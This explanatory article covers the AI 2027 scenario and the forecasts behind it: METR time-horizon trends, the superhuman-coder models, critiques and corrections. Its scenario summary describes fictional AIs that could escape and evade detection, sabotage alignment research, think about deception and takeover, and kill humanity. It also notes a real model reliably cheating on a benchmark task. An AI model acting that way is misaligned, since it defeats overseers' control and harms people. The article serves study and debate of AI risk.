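# The timeline and takeoff forecasts behind AI 2027 and the policy responses tied to them

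## What AI 2027 says and what it forecasts

AI 2027 is a month-by-month scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop from mid-2025 to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit funded mainly by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor, published it online on 3 April 2025. In the scenario, an American AI company automates its own programming in March 2027. By that December, it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

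Four people wrote the content. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and had written a similar forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who specialised in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. He announced AI 2027 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, where he praised Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast and listed some of its misses, such as a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda.

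Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again, and did this "many times", according to the foreword to the PDF edition. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies and governments.

### The story up to October 2027

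The main company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American lab is ahead. Its rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can speed up AI research, and in late 2025 it finishes training Agent-1, which is good at many things and best at helping with this research. By early 2026, Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster.

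Most of the later plot in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* depends on its "progress multiplier," which measures how much AI speeds up research on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI yields what a week and a half would yield without it, including the time experiments take to run. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same hardware, and about half to increased computing power (compute). The multiplier doesn't apply to compute, which keeps growing at its ordinary pace, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up total progress only about fivefold. Algorithmic progress also has limits. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year, a multiplier of 100 would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times in all before diminishing returns set in.

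In mid-2026 China's leadership begins to pool the country's AI research around DeepCent, another invented company, which has far less compute than OpenBrain. Agent-2 follows in January 2027 and triples OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and evade detection, and the company keeps the model in-house. In February Chinese spies steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

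Agent-3 arrives in March, built on two algorithmic advances. One lets the model reason in long vectors that humans cannot read ("neuralese") instead of in text. The other trains the model to do quickly what previously took it a lot of time and compute. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Algorithmic progress rises to only four times the human rate, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research are bottlenecks.

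The multiplier reaches 10 in June. In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI) and releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini, for sale. By August OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, while DeepCent is two months behind with a multiplier of 10. The White House draws up contingency plans to hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain and, as a last resort, to attack Chinese data centres. Agent-4 arrives in September, and each copy is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies running at about 50 times human speed, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

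In AI 2027, training rewards success at tasks much more reliably than honesty, so Agent-4 ends up misaligned, with aims other than those its developers tried to give it. Researchers find only circumstantial evidence of this. Some copies do better at alignment work (research on making AI pursue the intended goals) with random noise added, as if Agent-4 had been spending effort on sabotage, and probes of its internal activity flag thoughts about deception and takeover. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind.

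The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, which the AI Futures Project wrote first, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests, and by 2030 the AIs run everything and kill almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up some speed for a safer design and humans stay in control.

### The milestones

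Four milestones mark the way from automated coding to superintelligence.

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI that does all the coding in AI research as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times faster, in 30 times as many copies as there are human engineers, on 5% of the company's compute | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI that does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | August 2027 |
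| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The numbers in the SC definition come from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement on when SC will arrive. The 30-fold speed refers to how quickly the AI finishes a task, regardless of how fast it "thinks". SC covers only carrying out experiments. SAR adds research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

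AI 2027 places the superhuman coder (SC) and superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before the committee's October vote, so both endings include them. The November and December dates apply only if the committee decides to race.

Since December 2025 the authors have used two further terms. An automated coder (AC) is somewhat weaker than an SC. An AI company has an AC once it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. The authors now use "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

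### Story, forecasts and recommendations

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview of August 2026, Lifland said the team aimed to make the story as plausible as its level of detail allowed. On the largest matters (timing, misalignment, government involvement), they tried to write what they thought most likely. They were less sure of the details, and Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs end up with in the story. The team also didn't simply choose the most likely event for every month, because a story built that way would contain too few surprises. They did not intend the plot as a prediction of each event in it, or the slowdown ending as a plan.

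The AI 2027 team is less confident about the later parts of its scenario. Up to the end of 2026, it mostly extended existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. For 2027, it thought AI's progress from research engineer to superhuman at everything could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. The team's tabletop exercise starts in April 2027, which it calls the last point in the scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction.

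The numerical forecasts are in five supplements listed on the AI Futures Project's *Research* page: compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The timelines forecast covers when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive. The takeoff forecast covers how long it will then take to reach superintelligence, and its published distributions are conditional on SC arriving in March 2027. The scenario's date of December 2027 for superintelligence therefore depends on both an early SC and a fast takeoff.

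The dates in the story are at most loosely based on these models. Lifland told AXRP that the compute numbers went more or less straight into the scenario, but that the timelines and takeoff work came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The takeoff forecast helped space the milestones, but otherwise the two supplements mainly explain the team's reasoning. The year came from Kokotajlo, whose median was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. Alexander wrote at Astral Codex Ten that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's single most likely year, and because it would have been annoying to change. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, faster than roughly four in five of the outcomes they had in mind.

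AI 2027 makes few policy recommendations. The AI Futures Project states in the foreword that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and repeats this where the scenario splits into its race and slowdown endings. For the slowdown ending, the authors asked what would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same bad position in October 2027. They think the committee's choice to slow down is better than its choice to race, but they reject many of the decisions in both branches. In 2025 they promised recommendations that would look quite different.

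### Time horizon

The SC forecast relies heavily on a measure called the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than how long the AI runs. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded at about 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon; in METR's data, going from 50% to 80% cuts it about fivefold. Horizons are given in working time, so a "year" means 2,000 hours.

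METR found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and about every four months from 2024. In the scenario, by March 2027 AIs succeed at 80% of software tasks that would take a skilled human years. Doubling every four months would not be enough to reach that level, because six doublings in two years would only extend a 15-minute horizon to 16 hours, or two working days. The scenario therefore requires superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

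### Likeliest year and median date

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models of SC's arrival. One extends the time-horizon trend. The other starts from a test of AI research tasks and estimates how long the remaining gaps to real work will take to close. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also gave estimates with the second model. All of them then made an "all-things-considered" forecast, their final view after allowing for what the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the wider economy. These were the medians in April 2025:

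| Forecaster | Time-horizon model | Benchmark model | All things considered | 80% interval of the final view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch (3 forecasters) | none | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. The 80% interval leaves a 10% chance on either side. None of the final medians falls in 2027, though 2027 was among the most likely years in every model.

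These two facts are consistent because the forecasts are skewed. SC cannot arrive in the past, but unforeseen obstacles could delay it for decades, so the probability is concentrated in the next few years, with a long tail after that. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give SC a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the other 45% thinly over the following decades. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, though its probability is only 20%. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Moving some of the tail from 2040 to 2060 would change neither figure, but moving probability from 2028 into the 2030s would push back the median without changing the mode.

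In Lifland's April 2025 run of the benchmark model, the modal year was 2027, the median was December 2028, and the 80% interval ran past 2050. His final view was even later because, as he explained afterwards, he gave some weight to the possibility that the models were flawed or incomplete.

Many readers nevertheless took 2027 for the authors' confident prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by AI Futures Project in early 2026, lists the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* among the outlets that implied this. The authors also concede, fairly, that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. The April 2025 text, in the copy of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives their medians as 2028 to 2030 and their modes as 2027 to 2028, but in an explanatory passage deep in the March 2027 chapter. A note in the website's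 foreword followed only in November 2025. Medians for AGI were a little later than those for SC. In April 2025, Lifland's AGI median was 2031 and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

### The assumption of no slowdown

Lifland and Jurkovic's SC forecast assumes no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no significant disruption of supply chains, and no slowdown, whether governments impose it or companies choose it. The medians and intervals above therefore assume that nobody takes measures like those in the slowdown ending, and do not account for how likely such measures are. A forecaster who expected governments to step in early would have to put SC later. In the scenario, the slowdown decision does not affect when SC arrives, because the committee meets seven months after OpenBrain has built one.

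## The first coder forecast: extending the trend in task length

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models to forecast when the superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. The simpler one was based on METR's time horizons. They took the horizon AI had reached by March 2025, estimated how fast it would grow, and calculated when it would be long enough for an SC. With Lifland's estimates, the model's median date was August 2027.

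Task length may be a better measure of ability for AIs than for people. A good human programmer can write both short and long programs, and people usually do better on a hard task if they have more time, whereas AIs stop improving once a task is beyond their horizon. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project's blog post about the method, traces this difference to training. AI companies train their models mostly on very short tasks, which are cheap to run and easy to grade, and no model can practise a long task, such as founding a company, a billion times.

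### The inputs

The forecast starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. To estimate the doubling time, the forecasters weighed METR's seven-month trend against the faster trend since 2024, which was based on only a few models. METR thought that new training in multi-step work might explain the speed-up, and that the effect could either continue or be a one-time boost. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months.

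They disagreed much more about the horizon an SC needs. Lifland thought AIs could automate large coding projects once they could fairly consistently do work that takes top engineers six months. He then raised the requirement to 10 work-years (20,000 hours) on METR's tests, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He raised it because the tests give clearer feedback than real work, and because the people who set the human times were competent but not the best, and were new to the code. Such newcomers took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in METR's own software.

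Jurkovic's central estimate was only about 1.5 work-months, or 250 hours. He noted that the human test-takers themselves had a horizon of about 90 minutes on METR's measure, so AI might outperform people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years. (The AI Futures Project attributes the low human score to people giving up on long tasks that paid them little.)

The forecasters also had to decide whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. Lifland told AXRP that he had chosen the 10% change per doubling crudely because it seemed about right.

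The forecasters then added only four months to their forecast for AIs to reach the speed and cost that an SC requires, because AIs in METR's tests were already about five times faster than people and 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. They subtracted 1.2 months because companies have better models in-house than the public ones METR had tested.

The simulation repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs. In the original version, the 15-minute starting point and the 10% rate of change stayed fixed.

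### From 15 minutes to ten years

The dates in this table are calculated directly from the central estimates, not taken from the simulation. The calculation starts from March 2025 and leaves out the two small adjustments and any help AI gives to AI research.

| Change in doubling time | Lifland's target (20,000 hours) | Jurkovic's target (250 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None: every doubling takes 4.5 months | 73 months (spring 2031) | 45 months (December 2028) |
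| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 37 months (spring 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 168 months (early 2039) | 71 months (early 2031) |

Increasing the horizon from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours, a factor of 80,000, takes about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is 37 months for 16.3 doublings.

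The sum of this series never exceeds 45 months, however many terms it has, so on this curve the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028 and reaches every finite target before then. Lifland's target is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the curve reaches it less than eight months later. If the doubling time stayed constant, the gap would be 28 months.

The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends on only two numbers, the present doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Changing that percentage from 10% to 5% would move the date to September 2032, and changing it to 15% would move it to September 2027. If the percentage stayed at 10% but the present doubling time were seven months, the date would be January 2031.

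### Adding AI's help with research

The model's median is earlier than most of these dates because AI also speeds up AI research. In the typical run, reaching an SC requires about 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland set the progress multiplier at about 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 when an SC arrives, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 40 for the second figure. Because the multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half of progress, the overall pace rises from 1.05 to 4.75 times the 2024 rate.

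By this calculation, the speedup lets AI companies make 60 months of progress in about 31. Subtracting 1.2 months for unreleased models gives September 2027, within a month of the simulated median. Including the four months for cost and speed, the same calculation gives mid-2028 for Lifland's target if the doubling time stays constant and late 2026 if it shortens. AI's help therefore cuts the wait roughly in half, but this estimate depends on a multiplier for a system that doesn't exist yet.

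This part of the model contained two mistakes. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and physicist, published a long critique of the timelines forecast and tested the model by running it backwards. It implied progress multipliers below 1 before 2025, as though AI had been slowing research down, but Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30% in 2022–2024.

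The AI 2027 team explained in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that the cause was a bug. The code should have made AI's added contribution grow at a constant percentage rate from 0.1 to 7.5, then added 1 for the humans. Instead, it made the whole multiplier grow that way, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to an SC, the multiplier was therefore 3.06 rather than the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Fixing the bug alone made the median nine months later.

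The other mistake was in the model's design. Lifland had assumed that if AI doubles the speed of software research, software improves twice as fast. That ignored diminishing returns, since researchers make the easy discoveries first. A revision in May 2025 corrected this and moved the model's median by another 13 months.

### The dispute over shorter doublings

Lifland's main argument for shorter doublings is that the skills long projects need, such as dividing work into parts, noticing mistakes and changing plans, are useful many times within a project and carry over to other projects. An AI that can complete a 100-year task must already have these skills, so it needs to learn little more to complete a 500-year task. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, by contrast, may require many unrelated pieces of knowledge.

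titotal doubted that this would hold for language models, which depend heavily on training data. Tutorials and worked examples are plentiful for short tasks and scarce for long ones. An amateur might finish a week-long job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long one takes real experience.

METR's researchers had made a more abstract argument. If an AGI can do everything that human experts can, it succeeds at tasks of any length and its horizon is infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so at some point growth must become faster than exponential.

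In April 2025 the forecasters put this argument in a footnote and expressed doubts about it. METR scores an AI on its own success rate, not on whether it beats a human, and even a superhuman AI might succeed less often as tasks get longer. By December Lifland found the argument more convincing. He counts an AI as successful only if it works at least as fast as a human and uses no more than a matching share of compute, so the AI gets more time and compute for longer tasks. He imagined human coders running at 100 times normal speed, who could make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary coder takes to make one. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and they could recognise a correct solution, they would succeed about 87% of the time.

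If AGI is possible, this is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect it in 2025. Growth could remain close to exponential until shortly before AGI, and Lifland expected the effect to become substantial only once horizons reached weeks or months. To check the 10% rate, he estimated how hard various increases in horizon would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks gave about 7% per doubling, while comparing the latter with the step from one to four years gave about 30%. By his own estimates, the 10% rate is therefore too high at shorter horizons and too low at longer ones.

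titotal also objected that the starting horizon makes no difference to when the curve becomes infinite. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would get there on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the initial doubling time too. How quickly the horizon doubles should depend on how capable the AI already is, so a weaker AI belongs further back on the same curve. This answers the nanosecond example, but the date still depends entirely on the two numbers that Lifland and Jurkovic had to estimate.

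METR's data are not enough to determine those numbers. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the same measurements and saw almost no difference in how well they fit, even though one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The AI 2027 team agreed that many lines fit the data, and wrote that this part of the critique would have been "very at home on our own blog". They also agreed that the apparent speed-up since 2024 was weak evidence that doubling times were shortening. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as reasonably put the infinite horizon in 2045, Lifland said that forecasters would have to rely on intuition until they could agree on a trend and how to extend it.

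The team completely withdrew one argument, which was that a shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it strengthened the case for shorter doublings. titotal pointed out that it weakened the case. If companies used to wait seven months before a release and now wait one, the older models existed earlier than their release dates suggest, so recent growth has been slower than it looks.

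Despite these concessions, Lifland decided that his original 45% probability that doublings would get shorter had been too low. By the time he spoke to AXRP, he put it at about 90% in the model that replaced this one in December 2025, though with a wide range of possible rates.

Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few smaller changes by the team, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 and added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

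The forecasters still disagree with titotal about whether such a forecast should guide anyone's decisions. titotal wanted a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone relied on it, and advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people can't avoid taking a position on timelines. Someone deciding whether to spend years at law school, for example, is betting on how soon AGI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. He considers a flawed model better than none for important decisions. That seems right, but the model's median changed by two years within months of publication, which is a reason to give its exact dates little weight.

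### The publicised graph

A separate dispute concerned the graph that most readers saw, which was in an explanatory box in AI 2027 and showed the 80% horizon rising from past models to an SC in March 2027. After publication, Kokotajlo and Alexander shared versions that added newly released models. Alexander wrote that the new results fell on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo called them consistent with the prediction but said it was far too early to be sure.

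titotal found that the curve had not come from either of the team's models. Lifland had drawn it as a simplified picture of the scenario, with each doubling 15% shorter than the last instead of 10%, to allow roughly for AI's help with research. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time. While preparing their reply, the team found that the graph also contained a bug. The code shortened each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon, which made the curve rise too quickly in 2025. Few of the model runs that produce an SC in March 2027 rise that fast.

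The team apologised for the bug and added real model runs to the graph on the website. They accepted that they should have used a real run from the start, or at least explained that the curve was only an illustration. But they denied that the graph had exaggerated their case. A typical run was lower in 2025, they argued, so if the graph had shown one, the new results would have looked like even stronger evidence for early dates.

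That is a fair point about early dates in general, but results well above a typical run are also evidence against the model that produced the run. The team also conceded that the new results were mainly evidence of how fast the horizon was doubling and showed little about whether the doublings were getting shorter.

### METR's measurements up to 2026

METR has since changed its set of tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave 50% horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. In March METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours.

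The 80% figure can be roughly compared with the forecast. The table gives the horizon that each version of the model implies for May 2026, 14 months after the starting point, again calculated from Lifland's central estimates.

| Doubling time | No AI help with research | AI help as first published | AI help with the bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 4.5 months | 2.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 2.6 hours |
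| 4.5 months, then 10% less each time | 2.9 hours | 10 hours | 4.3 hours |

The measured horizon of about 3 hours is well above the one hour that METR's seven-month trend would have given, so the forecasters' choice of a faster doubling time looks good so far. It is also well below the 10 hours implied by the version that put an SC in late 2026, which combined shrinking doubling times with the published estimate of AI's help. The measurement doesn't distinguish between the other versions, particularly since METR changed the tasks between the two measurements.

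The scenario itself requires much faster growth. The horizon would have to double more than nine times in ten months to go from 3 hours in May 2026 to even one work-year in March 2027.

METR's current tests may not be able to measure growth on that scale. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its tests include too few tasks long enough to challenge the best models. It calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so uncertainty about the first affects the second.

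The versions of the forecast become easy to tell apart only at longer horizons. Without AI's help, constant doublings would give an 80% horizon of about 10 hours in March 2027, and shortening ones about 38 hours. The corresponding 50% horizons would be roughly 50 and 190 hours, far beyond what METR's tests can measure reliably. Lifland told AXRP that, if he is right, AIs' success rates should also start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, but he thought this had probably not happened yet.

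## The second coder forecast: from a saturated benchmark to real work

An AI could have a very long time horizon on METR's tests and still be unable to replace an AI company's engineers, whose work is messier than the tests. In the first model, Lifland allowed for this by raising the required horizon from six months to ten years. The second model, called benchmarks-and-gaps, divides the difference between the tests and real work into separate obstacles and estimates how long each will take to overcome. Lifland gave it significantly more weight for that reason. With his estimates, the model's median date for a superhuman coder (SC) was December 2028, 16 months later than the first model's.

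The forecast has two stages. First, AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. It then has to cross seven "gaps" between RE-Bench and the work of a superhuman coder (SC).

### RE-Bench and the score of 1.5

RE-Bench has seven tasks like those that engineers at AI companies do, such as speeding up a piece of chip-level code or fine-tuning the old language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Each comes with a scoring function that people and AIs can run at any time while they work. A solution that matches the reference solution scores 1, and better solutions score higher. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which held the record among AIs in April 2025, scored about 0.6 using "best-of-K", which means making several attempts and keeping the highest-scoring one.

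Lifland and Jurkovic used only five of the tasks. They left out one that a model could succeed at by luck with enough attempts, and another on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated once an AI averaged 1.5 without costing more than a human. METR had estimated a range for the highest achievable score on each of the seven tasks, and the midpoints of those ranges averaged 1.67. The forecasters chose 1.5 to make sure the target was achievable. About 95% of human attempts score below 1.5, but they thought even the best human would average only about that much in eight hours, because high scores are harder to get on some tasks than on others and luck plays a part.

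To estimate when AI would get there, they fitted a logistic curve, the S-shape that benchmark scores often follow. The score rises slowly at first, fastest when it is halfway to its ceiling, and slowly again near the top:

score = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the date, U is the ceiling, m is the date at which the score reaches half of U, and k sets how steep the curve is. The forecasters fitted k and m to the record scores so far. They drew U from a normal distribution that they chose themselves, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25.

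On this curve, the score reaches 1.5 at a time ln(1.5/(U − 1.5))/k after the halfway date, where U is the ceiling. This delay is 1.1/k for a ceiling of 2 and 1.8/k for 1.75, and it grows without limit as the ceiling approaches 1.5. Within the range the forecasters tried, changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by about half a year. The fit put saturation in 2026.

The forecasters then set their own dates, treating the fit as only one consideration. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave August 2025 to November 2026. They suspected the curve was slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

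### The seven gaps

Lifland and Jurkovic expected that an AI able to saturate RE-Bench would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. Each remaining gap ends at a milestone that keeps the earlier requirements and adds a new one, so AI has to reach the milestones in order, and the months between them add up. The table gives the forecasters' medians in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with 80% intervals in brackets.

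| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish coding projects that take people weeks, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Do this in codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Work without tests, from a vague description of the goal | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
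| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that depend on one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 agents for every human engineer, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Unknown others | Meet whatever else an SC requires | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
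| **Sum of medians (illustration only)** | | **43** | **33** | **75** |

The simulation draws a value for every gap and adds those values up, instead of using the sums in the last row. A gap can be far larger than its median but never smaller than zero, so the median of the total is somewhat higher than the sum of the medians. The forecasters also gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7, because they thought that if one turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. The correlation makes very long totals more likely.

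The time-horizon gap is the largest gap in both Lifland's and Jurkovic's forecasts. Lifland guessed that an AI scoring 1.5 on RE-Bench would succeed at about 60% of eight-hour tasks, which he converted to an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. The centre of his range for the milestone was about 90 hours. Getting there takes roughly five doublings, or 15 months at the central doubling time of three months, which is close to the simulated medians of 16 and 18. The 90-hour target is much shorter than the first model's ten years because the other gaps now account for the messiness of real work. This model also measures horizons against top experts, who need less time for a task than METR's test-takers did.

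Engineering complexity refers to the size of the code. Saturating RE-Bench requires changing about 250 lines in files that total 500, whereas this milestone requires changing more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of more than 500,000. Lifland estimated that an AI that had already crossed the time-horizon gap would need the equivalent of two more doublings in project size, which would take six months. He halved that time because nothing else about the task would get harder at the same time.

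### Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait

FutureSearch's gaps add up to 32 months more than Lifland's. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch endorsed the method, and he and his colleagues roughly accepted the dates for saturating RE-Bench. They expected the time-horizon gap to take five months less than Lifland did. They disagreed with him mainly about what an AI would still lack after closing that gap.

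Feedback loops account for the largest difference, about 12 months. RE-Bench lets an AI check its score at any time, but engineers in a company often have to judge without a score whether work is good. Lifland first guessed that losing best-of-K and other feedback would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10, because many real tasks are much harder to evaluate, and then took only 10% to 50% of the result, because an AI that can finish massive coding projects must already be able to handle a lot of poor feedback. He used OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges into an interval of 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought looked roughly right.

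Jurkovic's median was 3 months, which he called mostly an intuitive guess, but his reasoning gives 6 to 12 months. He estimated that best-of-K was worth four to eight months of progress and covered about a third of the gap, which made the whole gap 12 to 24 months. He expected AIs to have closed half of it before reaching this stage.

FutureSearch expected longer horizons to do less to solve the problem. Schwarz argued that if a software task takes a person six months, developers will probably need about that long to produce training examples or check the AI's output. FutureSearch also pointed out that an AI in a company would have to serve dozens of people whose aims are unclear and keep changing.

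Schwarz's argument is strong if AIs have to practise tasks as long as those they will do, but much weaker if the skills needed for long projects carry over from shorter ones. Whether skills carry over is also the central question in the dispute over shorter doublings. Jurkovic did one rough check with METR's data, comparing tidier tasks with "messier" ones that resemble real work more closely. AI's best success rate on messier tasks lagged its progress on tidier ones by 15 months for tasks under an hour and by seven months for longer tasks. Both lags are well above his median of 3 months and below FutureSearch's 18.3 months, though some of the lag might disappear as AIs cross the earlier gaps.

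FutureSearch added another eight months for engineering complexity. Its forecasters thought very large code changes differed in kind from small ones, so the trend in project size might not continue. If training required artificial examples of such changes, good ones could be very hard to generate.

Lifland's and FutureSearch's estimates for cost and speed differ by about seven months. Epoch AI, a research institute, had found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a median factor of 50 a year, and Lifland saw an even faster fall on RE-Bench. FutureSearch expected a factor of about 10.

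In December 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note acknowledging a mistake in Lifland's estimate of this gap. He had reasoned about cost and speed instead of speed and the number of copies. The corrected calculation treats an agent working 30 times faster as worth 30², or 900, agents at normal speed, so 30 such agents per engineer amount to 27,000 times as much labour. Reaching that level would take about nine months on the RE-Bench trend and about 22 on Epoch's, whereas Lifland's original estimate was 6.9 months. FutureSearch's estimate of 13.5 months falls between the two corrected figures.

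The remaining large difference, nine months, is in the allowance for unknown obstacles. Schwarz's leading candidate for such an obstacle was communication between agents. Even when humans choose the research direction, a team of agents given a single task must decide which approach to try first, divide up the work and combine the results.

FutureSearch's median was January 2032 within the model and November 2033 all things considered.

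### Speedups along the way

In this forecast too, AI's help with research shortens the wait for an SC. Jurkovic estimated that when AI saturated RE-Bench, algorithmic progress would be 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, and Lifland roughly agreed. They thought agents at that level might make many researchers 50% more productive, but that limited compute for experiments could mean algorithmic progress sped up by only 15%. The progress multiplier then grows as AI crosses the gaps, reaching 5.5 in Jurkovic's central estimate and 8.5 in Lifland's by the time an SC arrives.

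With these central estimates, Lifland's 43 months become about 22 calendar months and Jurkovic's 33 become about 19, because the multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half of progress. The middle of Lifland's range for saturating RE-Bench is around the end of 2026. Adding 22 months gives an SC in autumn 2028, a few months before the full simulation's median.

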